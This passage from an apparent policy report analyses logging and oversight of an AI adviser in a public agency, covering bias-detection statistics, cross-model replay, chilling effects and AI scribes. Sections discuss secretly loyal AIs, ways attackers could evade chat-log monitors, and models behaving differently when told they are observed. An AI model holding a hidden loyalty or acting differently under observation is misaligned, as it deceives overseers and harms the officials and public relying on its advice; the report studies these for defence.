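A person could check every flag in about 90 hours and find 69 cases, which is far more efficient than reading at random. But they would also open about 1,000 blameless conversations every month, and the staff who wrote them would be right to dislike it. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut that number to about 100. A second model could recheck the flags before a person saw them, although it would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

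The random sample is still worth keeping, because software finds only what someone has told it to look for. The agency could set aside 4,330 conversations as it records them and delete the rest after a short period, once the software has scanned them. It would then keep about one conversation in 23 beyond that period.

### How many it takes to detect a tilt

For a tilt, the agency needs a count of recommendations. Assume for the moment that an unbiased system would recommend settling in exactly 50% of relevant conversations. The number of conversations required is approximately

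*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the size of the tilt, so that a shift from 50% to 55% is 0.05. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no tilt in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a tilt that is really there, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when both answers are equally likely.

The table applies the formula to several tilts. If the agency does not know what an unbiased system would recommend, it can compare two groups of conversations, such as those before and after a change of model, but each group then has to be twice as large. The last column assumes that 200 of the agency's conversations each month concern whether to settle.

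| Tilt from 50% | Conversations needed, known baseline | Conversations needed in each of two groups | Time to collect, known baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 60% | 196 | 392 | 1 month |
| To 55% | 784 | 1,568 | 4 months |
| To 52% | 4,900 | 9,800 | 2 years |
| To 51% | 19,600 | 39,200 | 8 years |

The agency has 100,000 conversations a month, but only 200 of them bear on this question. If it deleted everything after 30 days, it would never hold enough of them to detect a shift to 55%. Keeping a tally for four months, rather than the text, would be enough. Each conversation would get one line giving the month, the model version, the type of question, the option recommended and a code in place of the official's name. The line would leave out the official's doubts about the cost figures and anything about her director.

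A tally's accuracy depends on the software that fills it in. If the software records the recommendation correctly only 90% of the time, and errs equally in both directions, a real shift to 55% will look like a shift to 54%. Detecting it would take 1,225 conversations instead of 784. The agency should hand-check a few hundred entries while it still has the text. It should also expect false alarms if it watches many subjects at once. With twenty tallies and no real shift in any of them, one on average would cross the 5% threshold by chance.

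A shift to 52% would add about four recommendations to settle each month, which a single agency could reasonably decide is too small to pursue. But the same system might be advising a hundred agencies, and the combined effect would then be large. Twenty-five agencies of this size could detect the shift in a month by pooling their tallies, without sharing any text their staff had typed.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the baseline is known, because no one knows how often a perfect adviser would recommend settling. If the proportion of recommendations to settle rises from 50% to 55% after an update, the new model may be biased, or that month's appeals may have been stronger.

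### Running stored queries on other models

Replay avoids the problem of changing cases by putting the same question to different models. The agency takes a stored query about an appeal, with its replay fields, and runs it on one or more other models. Someone who does not know which model wrote which answer records the option each answer recommends. The agency then counts how often the recommendations differ.

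Replay requires fewer conversations because both models answer the same queries. Suppose that in 10% of queries only the agency's model recommends settling, and in 5% only the comparison model does. The agency's model then recommends settling five percentage points more often, and about 470 stored queries would be enough to detect the difference. Comparing two separate batches of conversations would require 1,568 in each.

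The comparison model needs the documents as they were when the original system answered. If it searches the store again, it may retrieve a newer note and give a different answer for that reason alone. If the original system used a stored memory about the official, the agency needs that too. Replay works best on opening questions, since an official's later messages respond to the original model's answers. A model's answers also vary between runs, so the agency should run each query several times.

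Replay is probably the best available test for omission. If three other models all suggest temporary caseworkers and the agency's model does not, a reviewer has a specific omission to investigate. But the difference does not show which model is right. The agency's model may have left out caseworkers because it was the only one to account for a hiring freeze mentioned in the documents.

Agreement between models is only limited evidence that none of them is misaligned. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) recommends having models from several companies check one another's work to catch one that someone has covertly trained to serve a particular person or state. One attacker is unlikely to have corrupted every company's model, so the uncorrupted models should expose the corrupted one. But Banerjee points out that if alignment is very hard, every company may accidentally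 produce a misaligned model at the same time. Models with the same fault would then agree with one another. Cross-checking also requires rival models of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead.

Replay also reduces privacy, because running an official's memo on a competitor's model gives the memo to a second company. The agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. That model would be weaker but might be good enough to reveal a large difference. Removing the sensitive details first would protect the official, but it may also change the advice.

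The vendor can also make replay impossible by retiring the model. The agency could still compare the original answer with answers from other models, but it could not rerun the original model to see whether that answer was typical or an accident of one run. It also could not test whether changing one detail, such as the claimant's nationality, changed the recommendation. The agency should therefore run its comparisons every month or so instead of waiting until it suspects a problem. If the model is open-weight, the agency can keep a copy. Once a hosted model is gone, old replay fields lose much of their value, and the case for keeping the text they contain is much weaker.

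### Whether chat logs are enough to catch a secret loyalty

Misaligned influence can be deliberate, as when someone gives an AI a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. According to the paper, researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in forms that evade black-box auditing, which tests a model only by asking it questions.

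Banerjee argues that defenders "only need to monitor human-AI chat logs". If this were right, logging would be much simpler, because nobody would have to interpret the AI's own behaviour. Banerjee claims that secret loyalties become most dangerous once AI systems can carry out AI research, since a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. Installing a secret loyalty would be technically difficult, so an attacker would probably direct an automated researcher to do it. The attacker would have to describe the goal in something close to ordinary language, and in enough detail to be useful. Monitors could look for that message, which would be the only human contribution to the attack.

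Part of this argument is persuasive. As AI systems become more capable, their work may become harder to read, but people's instructions to them will not. Few people have access to the tools for training a frontier model, so a company could log those people's instructions in detail without recording anyone else.

These logs, however, belong to the company that trains the model. Even if the example agency kept everything its staff typed, it would not have the message that installed the loyalty, only the slightly biased advice that resulted. Banerjee's argument therefore gives AI companies a reason to log their own researchers, but not a reason for the agency to log its caseworkers more heavily.

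Even inside an AI company, the argument depends on the attacker using a monitored system. Banerjee worries most about senior executives and technical leads, and notes that they can bypass monitoring requirements, so the log would be weakest against the people most likely to attempt the attack. An attacker could also write the training code by hand or use an unlogged model. Banerjee considers this work too hard for one person without substantial help from AI. That may be true of a broad and durable loyalty, but it is less convincing for a narrow one.

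An attacker using a monitored system could try to make the request look innocent. Researchers have legitimate reasons to build secretly loyal models, since they study them, so a request for one would not prove an attack. An attacker could also split the job into several requests that would not be alarming individually. Banerjee says only that a human "(probably) can't easily obfuscate" the message. Monitors would have the same base-rate problem as the agency has with its flags, because real attacks would be very rare and similar-looking requests fairly common.

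How long records are kept also matters. A loyal model that trains its own successor can pass the loyalty on without any further human message, so the instruction that caused a tilt may be several model generations old by the time anyone notices the tilt. A company that deletes such instructions after 30 days would no longer have a record of it.

Accidental misalignment leaves no such message, because no one asked for it. Banerjee makes this contrast to show that secret loyalties are the easier problem. Chat logs therefore cannot be enough to detect misaligned influence in general, since an overseer does not know beforehand whether someone caused a bias deliberately.

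Banerjee also suggests testing models for loyalty to particular principals, and estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials of hostile states and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes all relevant insiders. A tester could invent situations in which each candidate's interests are at stake and check whether the model favours them. This requires no access to staff's private conversations, so an agency or its vendor could do it without making staff less candid. The ICML paper's finding about black-box auditing suggests that such tests would miss some loyalties, which is a reason to keep the tally of real recommendations as well.

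### Influence aimed at a few powerful people

Someone who wanted to steer an agency would gain most by influencing the handful of people who run it. Aggregate analysis is worst at detecting this influence, because the minimum group size that protects individuals also excludes small groups from the results.

Suppose four senior officials account for 10 of the 200 monthly conversations about settling. The system recommends settling to them 90% of the time, and to everyone else 50% of the time. Across the whole agency the rate is 52%, which would take about two years of conversations to distinguish from chance. An analyst who could look at the senior officials' conversations separately would need only about a dozen, or five weeks' worth, to detect the bias. A rule that discards any group with fewer than, say, 20 accounts would prevent this separate analysis.

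Lowering the minimum could harm privacy. Anthropic's definition of a privacy harm includes learning something sensitive about the members of a small, identifiable group, and an agency's leadership is such a group. With so few people, any finding about the advice they received also reveals what they asked about. Even suppressing the group's figures may not hide them completely. In Anthropic's example, if 70 of 100 conversations are reported as showing low frustration and 29 as showing medium, anyone can work out that the remaining one was high. The larger minimums Anthropic plans will protect users better but make targeted influence harder to find.

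Anthropic's practice shows that one setting cannot serve both purposes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version for safety work that lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs drop the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. In one case, the runs exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

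The agency could similarly let a reviewer outside the senior officials' chain of command examine the advice those officials receive. It would waive the group-size rule for this reviewer and record each access. The four officials would then have less privacy than the other 1,996 people, which seems defensible because their decisions affect the public much more, but they are also the people whose candour the agency most needs.

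As a less intrusive check, the agency could replay an invented question about an appeal many times under a senior official's job title and many times under a caseworker's, changing nothing else. If the recommendation depends on the title, the agency has found the bias without reading anyone's conversations. The test would miss a system that identifies its targets by other signs, such as their writing style or the files they usually work on. To detect that, the reviewer would need the senior officials' real conversations.

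## Estimating how much legitimate use logging deters

The sample sizes an agency needs are all based on the assumption that officials will ask the AI system the same questions after they learn about the log as they did before, but some won't. An official who has been using the system to look up a neighbour's benefit claim may stop. Stopping such misuse is the only response to logging that leaves the agency better off.

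The chilling effect, displacement and writing for the record are all losses. An official who writes for the record keeps using the logged system but writes with a future reader in mind. She might leave out her suspicion about the cost figures and add a line about weighing every option fairly.

Suppose usage falls by 10% after the agency announces the log. The agency cannot tell from the log alone whether the drop is good, because deterred misuse, questions people gave up on and questions they took elsewhere all appear as missing conversations. The count also doesn't change when people keep asking questions but word them more guardedly because they are being logged.

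| Response | Number of logged conversations | Where else to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse deterred | Falls | Fewer improper searches in the case system |
| Legitimate use given up | Falls | Slower or weaker work |
| Displacement | Falls | Traffic to consumer chatbots, anonymous surveys |
| Writing for the record | Stays the same | Doubts that officials voice to colleagues but never type |

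### From Wikipedia traffic to a field experiment

Researchers began measuring chilling effects online after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main studies. Penney (2016) analysed more than 81 million views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects and found that traffic fell significantly after the leaks. Marthews and Tucker (2017) found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell across 41 countries. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose from June 2013.

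These studies observe real behaviour on a huge scale, but they cannot isolate its cause very well. Everyone heard the news at about the same time, so there was no unexposed group to compare against, and anything else that changed readers' interests that summer could have contributed. It helps that Marthews and Tucker tracked neutral search terms for comparison. The data are also totals, so they cannot show whether a particular person held back. The DuckDuckGo result suggests that some of the missing Google searches had moved to another search engine. Festic and colleagues add that research based on outside events has mostly concerned politics, so it provides little evidence about ordinary use.

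Their own experiment dealt with the missing comparison group by using each person as their own control. Over six weeks in 2023, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, they had a 70% chance of being randomly assigned a version that mentioned "dataveillance", the automated and continuous collection of people's digital traces. For example, one ordinary article covered new abortion bans in US states, while the dataveillance version covered women who were deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them. Participants thought the study was about news consumption.

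After reading about dataveillance, people were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of searching for information about it and pasting in a link fell by about 13%, and their odds of answering a personal question fell by about 23%. These effects are small, as the researchers say. Reactions varied, and a few people seem to have become more comfortable.

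The experiment is good evidence that reminders of surveillance make people hold back for a while, but weaker evidence of how much they hold back. An article about the specific danger of period-tracking data is a stronger deterrent than a line in a staff handbook. The researchers also dropped two topics where the dataveillance version had not made people feel more watched, which may have raised the estimate.

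The experiment provides little evidence on whether the effect lasts. People who happened to receive more of the dataveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. Nearly everyone received the articles about 70% of the time, so exposure varied little between people, and the nonsignificant results don't show that the effect wears off.

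Asking people directly produces much larger numbers. In a 2020 survey that Festic and colleagues cite, 20% to 45% of Swiss internet users said they held back in various online activities because of dataveillance. Some of the gap may be real, since the experiment measured only the effect of an extra reminder on people who already felt watched. But people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

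### What happens when an employer can see AI use

An agency's staff have more reason to care about a manager than about an anonymous data collector. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this with 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, whose job was to sort 50 blurred photographs into categories such as "bear" and "oven". For each photograph, a worker chose a category, saw an AI system's recommendation if it differed, and could then switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would score them afterwards, and 30% would be offered more work at double the pay.

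For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were right. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This added visibility reduced switching from 30.5% of rounds to 26.2%, a relative fall of about 14%. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

The workers deferred less to the AI, but they did not become better at spotting bad advice. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers without getting more of them right, and Almog calculates that they lost about as much accuracy as they would have by ignoring some of the AI's advice at random. In the example agency, the same reluctance would make officials harder for a misaligned AI to steer, but it would make them reject sound recommendations along with biased ones.

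The evaluator in this experiment saw only a percentage, with no text, so the workers were reacting to the equivalent of log metadata. An agency that keeps only metadata but sends managers a monthly chart of who uses AI most could therefore deter a good deal of legitimate use, perhaps more than an agency that stores the full text of every interaction where managers can't access it.

Reassuring the workers did not help. They knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI. Almog also told half of the visible group that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, but that half behaved like the rest. The workers' fear turned out to be reasonable, because when Almog had returning workers score one another, with money at stake for predicting accuracy, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice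 slightly more than one wrong answer.

Almog thinks the experiment understates the effect in ordinary workplaces, where managers judge people on vaguer criteria. That is plausible, but the effect could also be smaller there, because the workers in the experiment had only half an hour to impress a stranger, while a permanent official has years to impress a manager. Vouching for the workers, which was meant to imitate a longer relationship, made no difference, but a sentence of praise is a weak substitute for years of working together.

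The reason an employer gives for monitoring may matter as much as the monitoring itself. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) ran a randomised trial on an online labour market, using software that tracks remote workers' activity. They varied whether workers remained under surveillance and whether the employer cited the workers' performance as the reason for that decision. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on output, but workers produced less when the employer didn't explain the decision.

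Clark reports the effect sizes in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, a University of California San Diego account of the trial, which had 434 workers. Less productive workers who had to keep the software without a stated reason produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off. More productive workers whose monitoring was removed without explanation also produced 17% less than those who stayed under it. Workers seem to have disliked not knowing why their manager kept or removed the monitoring.

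The trial measured output rather than candour, and its justifications concerned each worker's own performance. A different kind of reason, such as "We keep these records so that we can investigate wrongly rejected appeals", might work better or worse. The agency should explain its logging anyway, since doing so takes almost no effort.

Staff have to find the explanation for logging acceptable. In *Labor as Capital*, a preliminary draft, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do in the workplace. Half saw a version explaining that employers can train AI on records of their employees' work. Those workers were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or withhold documentation of how they do their jobs, and 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in exchange for a ban on monitoring individual work. Among workers with useful work information in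 personal messages or their own AI prompt history, those who saw this version were about 6% less willing to share it with their employer.

Most of these answers are people's predictions of their own behavior, so the percentages are a poor guide to what they will do. The direction is still believable, because officials who learn that the agency will use its log to automate casework have a motive to keep their best reasoning out of it, even if they have nothing to hide. An agency that wants the log only for oversight should commit in writing not to train AI on it.

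### What chatbot users say and what they do

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

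The survey can't show that people carry on despite their privacy complaints and that logging therefore deters very little use. Its respondents all still used ChatGPT, so it missed anyone who had left over the lack of privacy. Its questions covered which subjects people discuss, so it could also miss details they withhold. For example, someone can ask about a medication without mentioning the diagnosis that would make the answer useful.

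Each respondent also rated, out of 100, how appropriate it would be for somebody to obtain their chats in each of 30 invented scenarios. Tran and colleagues varied the recipient, the purpose, the type of conversation and the safeguards, and only the safeguards made a detectable difference. Collecting chats without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points, and leaving personal details in lowered it by about 2. Telling people that their data was collected did about as well as asking for their consent beforehand, which is useful for an employer because staff can rarely refuse freely. The average rating across all scenarios was only 38, however, so the safeguards made people dislike the sharing slightly less but did not make it acceptable to them.

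Surprisingly, respondents cared no more about an insurance company as a recipient than about a hospital. But the list did not include their own employer, and a study of people who could read one another's chats suggests that it matters a great deal whether the reader is someone they know.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, studied people in South Korea who share a chatbot account with family, friends, colleagues or strangers, usually to save money. They surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36. People sharing an account can usually open each other's conversations, and 30 of the 36 admitted to doing so, often despite an understanding that nobody would.

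Knowing this, people avoided personal subjects, wrote more formally and politely, deleted conversations, used temporary chats, or opened separate free accounts for private questions. Some preferred to share with strangers because they felt more self-conscious in front of friends. One team leader, whose company shared a single account, deleted everything to avoid giving colleagues the wrong impression, polished English-practice prompts so that they would read better, and did most personal chatting on a free account.

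The study had no comparison group, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so its results can't be used to estimate how common these responses to logging are. They do show that the same person can hold back one question, take another elsewhere, and word a third for whoever might read the log. Some participants also learned to write better prompts by reading other people's, a benefit that experiments on surveillance tend to miss.

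### Logs that hardly anyone reads

The example agency would most likely keep a log that is rarely read, and none of these studies tests that kind of log. The workers in Almog's study knew that an evaluator would look at their numbers. Song and colleagues interviewed people whose co-users did snoop. The Swiss participants read news stories about surveillance, and Kala and Lyons studied software that monitors people as they work.

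Reasonable arguments support expecting either a large deterrent effect or almost none. Festic and colleagues cite the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot tell whether the guard is watching and so behave as if he always is. If logging works the same way, the possibility that someone might read a conversation is enough to make users guarded, and rules about who can access the logs would do little to restore candour. But people may instead forget about a log that never affects them. Some ChatGPT users doubt that their chats are private but discuss their health anyway, which is consistent with this second possibility.

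The odds of having a conversation read can be very low. If reviewers at the example agency opened 100 of each month's 100,000 conversations, the average official, who has 50 a month, would have one opened about every 20 months. Publishing that figure might reassure people, but it might also remind them of the log, and the Swiss experiment suggests that reminders are what make people hold back. A useful experiment would give randomly chosen groups different odds of having a conversation read, tell each group its true odds, and compare what they ask. Until somebody runs it, any precise figure for the chilling effect of a rarely read log is a guess.

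### Messages that moved off the record

The best-documented case of displacement comes from American finance. US law requires securities firms and investment advisers to preserve business communications so that regulators can reconstruct what happened. Many of their employees instead discussed business over iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal on personal phones, and the firms kept no copies. Regulators call these messages "off-channel".

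The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in November 2024 that since December 2021 it had charged more than 100 firms over record-keeping failures and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The people responsible for enforcing the rules often broke them. Senior managers, partners and managing directors exchanged off-channel messages with colleagues, including junior staff they supervised, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024).

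The SEC has since turned against the campaign. In its April 2026 statement, which appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 for failing to preserve off-channel communications. It said these cases identified no direct harm to investors, and it treated them as a misuse of resources. In 2024 it had called compliance with the record-keeping rules essential to investor protection.

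The change of mind is about whether the fines were worthwhile, and nobody is suggesting that the messages were kept on the record. The lack of identified harm is also hard to interpret, because some of the evidence would have been in the missing messages. Still, the SEC's objection should worry anyone designing a log, because a regulator can spend years punishing gaps in a record without showing that the complete record would have protected anybody.

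The cases show that a written rule backed by very large penalties did not keep communication on the recorded channel. The fines don't measure how many messages moved off it, because they count the firms that the SEC caught, not total traffic. They also don't show why messages moved. Some employees may have been hiding misconduct, but texting is also convenient, and clients do it.

Officials can probably escape an AI log more easily than bankers can escape message logging, because a banker who switches to WhatsApp needs the other person to use it too, while an official who switches to a consumer chatbot needs only a phone. Blocking chatbots on office computers would not prevent this. Song and colleagues similarly predict that a crackdown on account sharing may push people towards riskier arrangements with less privacy and accountability. The agency's best defence is to give staff an approved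 system that is at least as good as the one on their phones, with a log they trust.

How much displacement harms detection depends on which conversations leave. The agency has 200 conversations a month about whether to settle appeals, and it needs 784 to detect a tilt from 50% to 55%. If a random 10% moved elsewhere, collecting enough would take about two weeks longer, which hardly matters. But the 20 that move each month are more likely to be the delicate ones, about a politically awkward case or a director's preferences. The agency could then correctly conclude that its own system is unbiased while a consumer chatbot influences its most important decisions.

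### Writing for the record and gaming it

Writing for the record is harder to detect than displacement, because the log looks complete instead of having a gap that an overseer may suspect. The official asks about the appeals backlog but doesn't mention that she distrusts the caseworker costs, so the system relies on those figures and gives her worse advice. An investigator who reads the conversation months later reasonably concludes that nobody doubted them.

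Doctors whose patients can read their notes, and central bankers whose transcripts eventually become public, face the same temptation. Almog provides a small measure of how people want their AI use to look to others. After the photograph task, workers chose one of three compliments to appear in the public feedback on their profile. When they believed the feedback would also disclose whether they used AI more than average, the share who chose praise for their confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26%. People will make an effort to look independent of AI, and they can easily do so in the prompts they write.

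Gaming is more deliberate, with people tailoring their behavior to whatever the overseer measures. If the agency rewards AI use, staff can produce trivial conversations. If a filter searches prompts for claimants' names, they can type initials. An official who has already decided to settle can rerun the question until the system recommends settling, then cite that answer. The most damaging form would be to work through a problem on a personal chatbot and then re-create a tidy version in the logged system. An investigator would find a real conversation with an accurate timestamp, but it would have had no influence on the decision.

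Some of this can be detected. The log can keep discarded answers as well as the final one, so that reviewers can see when someone asked the same question five times. When officials sign off on a case, they can note in the file which conversation they relied on. A first prompt that already contains the finished argument may be a sign that the conversation was staged. But each countermeasure adds to the record, which gives people another reason to use tools that aren't logged.

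It is easier to remove the motive for gaming the log. People game a log when it affects their pay, promotion or reputation, so the agency should keep it out of staff appraisals. Asking managers to disregard what they see is not enough. The evaluator in Almog's study had a similar instruction, and workers still changed their behaviour. If managers never receive the data, they cannot use it against anyone, and staff can believe that more easily than a promise of fairness.

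This would also preserve some of the deterrence the agency wants. Expecting a reviewer to investigate improper searches can deter an official from looking up a neighbour's claim, even if she doesn't expect her manager to browse her drafts. The design principle is reasonable, but its effect is unmeasured because none of the experiments separates deterred misuse from lost legitimate use.

### Models that are told they are watched

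Like the official, an AI model can change how it writes when it is told in its instructions that somebody is watching.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 argued about whether AI is conscious. The sets of debates differed only in a notice in the instructions, which said, for example, that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating the session, or that nobody was. Between the first round and the last, the diversity of the models' vocabulary increased by 24.9% under strict observation and by 20.6% when the notice said that the session was unobserved.

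That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was between strict observation and a notice describing an audience of researchers who were not monitoring the session. The study therefore shows that a notice about who is reading can change a model's register, but it is only weak evidence that observation itself does. The topic may have exaggerated any effect, because the notice also told some of the models that researchers were evaluating how they represented their own nature. The study also did not find that the models argued for different positions, and a bias towards settling would affect their positions, regardless of vocabulary.

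The possibility that a model behaves differently when observed still matters, because a log covers only recorded conversations. If the agency records every conversation under identical instructions, this is not much of a problem, since the log shows the behaviour its officials get. It matters more when the agency records only some conversations and the model can tell which, or when auditors use prompts that announce an audit. A clean record from the observed conversations would then be weak evidence about the others.

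The agency can check for this without reading anybody's chats. It can run each of a set of invented questions about appeals twice, once with a line saying that an auditor will review the answer and once without, and count how often the recommendation changes. It should also keep any mention of logging out of the model's standing instructions, while telling staff plainly about the logging. A capable model might still detect from other details that it is being tested, so finding no change would be only partly reassuring.

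### Measuring the effect with a staggered start

No published study covers the agency's situation, so it would do well to run its own. It has to do so before the new policy covers all staff, because afterwards there is no comparison group. The simplest way is to stagger the start. The agency picks half of its staff at random and begins storing the content of their conversations in January, then begins storing the other half's in April. From January to March, it compares how much the two halves use the system.

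People in both halves need to know which group they are in, since a log cannot deter people who don't know about it. The agency also needs to log the same metadata for both groups so that it can count their conversations. The trial therefore measures only the effect of adding content to a metadata log, not the effect of logging compared with no logging. Almog's result suggests that the metadata log may already have deterred some people.

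The number of people required in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much monthly use varies from person to person, and *d* is the fall to be detected. The 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Staff at the agency average 50 conversations a month, so a 10% fall is 5 conversations. Assume a standard deviation of 40, which is large because some people use the system all day and others hardly at all. Then *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 1,600 ÷ 25, or about 1,000 people per group. That is the agency's whole staff.

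The agency can run the trial with fewer people if it adjusts for how much each person used the system beforehand. A heavy user in December will probably be a heavy user in February, and removing that predictable difference makes the effect of logging easier to detect. If the correlation between use before and during the trial is 0.7, the trial needs about half as many people.

| Fall in use | People per group | People per group, using each person's past use |
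|---|---|---|
| 20% (10 conversations) | 251 | 128 |
| 10% (5 conversations) | 1,004 | 512 |
| 5% (2.5 conversations) | 4,014 | 2,047 |

In practice, the agency might not be able to keep the groups that small. Colleagues at neighbouring desks will talk about the log, and those in the unlogged group may become wary too. To prevent this, the agency could assign whole teams instead of individuals. But people in the same team tend to use AI in similar ways, so 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 people from different teams. If 5% of the variation in use is between teams of that size, the agency needs roughly twice as many people, which brings it back to about 1,000 per group.

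Without the adjustment for past use, a pilot with 100 people in each group, a likely size for an organisation's trial, could reliably detect only a fall of about 32% or more. If it showed no effect, the sensible conclusion would be that the pilot was too small. Even with 1,000 per group, the result would be uncertain by about 7% of average use in either direction, so a measured effect of zero would be compatible with the loss of 7,000 conversations a month across the agency. Smaller organisations could pool their results if they introduced the same kind of log with the same explanation.

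The trial should also last long enough to show whether people get used to the log. If use fell sharply in January but recovered by March, that would suggest the announcement caused the drop. A gradual shift to using phones instead over a year may be harder to notice, and by then the second group is also under the policy.

If use falls, the agency still has to work out which of the responses explains the drop. Its case-management system can show whether improper searches fell in the logged half. To measure displacement, the agency can count connections from each half's office computers to consumer chatbots without recording names or content, although this will miss phones on a mobile network. Staff may under-report their AI use if asked. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) in which people did so even in a low-stakes university survey.

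A list question protects respondents' privacy better, but its estimate is less precise. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "I have put work documents into a personal chatbot". The difference between the two averages estimates the share who have done it, without any individual having to admit it. With 1,000 people seeing each list, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a widespread habit from a rare one, but not to compare the logged and unlogged halves with any confidence.

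To test whether logging makes officials write for the record and voice fewer doubts, the agency could give both halves the same practice case, with an error planted in the cost figures, and ask everyone to prepare a memo with the system's help. Assessors who don't know which half a memo came from would check whether it questions the figures. If 60% of the unlogged staff and 50% of the logged staff raised the error, about 380 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Nobody would have to read the conversations, so the agency could keep its promise to the unlogged half.

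## Choosing between the raw recording and the signed record in medicine

Doctors already keep the kind of record that an AI log would create for officials. The note a doctor signs after a visit guides later care, supports the bill, and becomes evidence if the patient complains or sues. The doctor has to write it and can't choose who will read it. Until recently, it was usually the only record of the visit. AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the note, now produce a verbatim record as well, and clinics have to decide whether to keep both. About 30% of US doctors use an AI scribe, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

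### One visit through an AI scribe

*Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?*, a 2025 article by Goodman and Morgan in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes a fictional patient whose back pain feels "like fire across the side". The area hurts to touch, ibuprofen has not helped, and moving doesn't make the pain worse. IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes*, a post on a blog for prostate cancer patients, summarises the article.

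*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes how doctors used DAX Copilot, a commercial scribe. The doctor would ask for the patient's consent, start recording in a phone app, and stop at the end of the visit. She would usually have a draft note in under a minute. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. Either step can change the meaning. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that software may attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so that a symptom the doctor asked about becomes one the patient reported.

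In the invented visit, the draft records "musculoskeletal back pain" and lists physical therapy as the plan, but it omits the details that might have suggested shingles with no rash. The doctor can put them back before she signs. If she doesn't, a later reader of the signed note will have no reason to suspect anything is missing.

A visit transcribed by AI produces audio, a transcript, a draft and a signed note, and possibly summaries and system logs. Foley's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's advice to hospital lawyers, treats each as a separate record with its own risks. The signed note stays in the patient's file, and the rest is usually deleted within weeks or months. The Oman Observer article reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and that Microsoft says its Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90. SimplePractice's therapy software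 deletes the audio as soon as the transcript exists and the identifiable transcript after seven days, or earlier if the therapist signs the note, according to its *Transcript retention FAQs*. A patient who found a mistake in the note four months after the visit would be too late to check it against the audio or transcript under any of these policies.

### The case for deleting the recording

Byrne (2025), a risk manager at the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, sees "scant justification" in *Always On* for keeping the audio once an accurate note is in the file. Byrne expects any complete recording to be discoverable, meaning that a patient who sues could obtain it. Even a small inconsistency between the recording and the note could then cast doubt on the whole medical record, or suggest that the doctor signed without reading. Byrne adds that a clinic should be able to fend off accusations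 of destroying evidence if it consistently follows a written deletion policy.

An insurer has an obvious interest in less evidence, but there are better reasons to delete the recording. Doctors used to leave asides and off-the-record remarks out of the file. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that a recording captures them, along with details about relatives who never agreed to be recorded. Some patients also hold back when they know a recorder is running. One doctor in the Oman Observer article advises anyone who feels unable to speak freely to ask for the recorder to be turned off.

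Doctors also argue that the note records their judgement. During a visit a doctor may raise a possibility and drop it a minute later, and part of her skill is deciding what mattered. A reader who treats each passing thought in the transcript as a considered opinion will misunderstand her.

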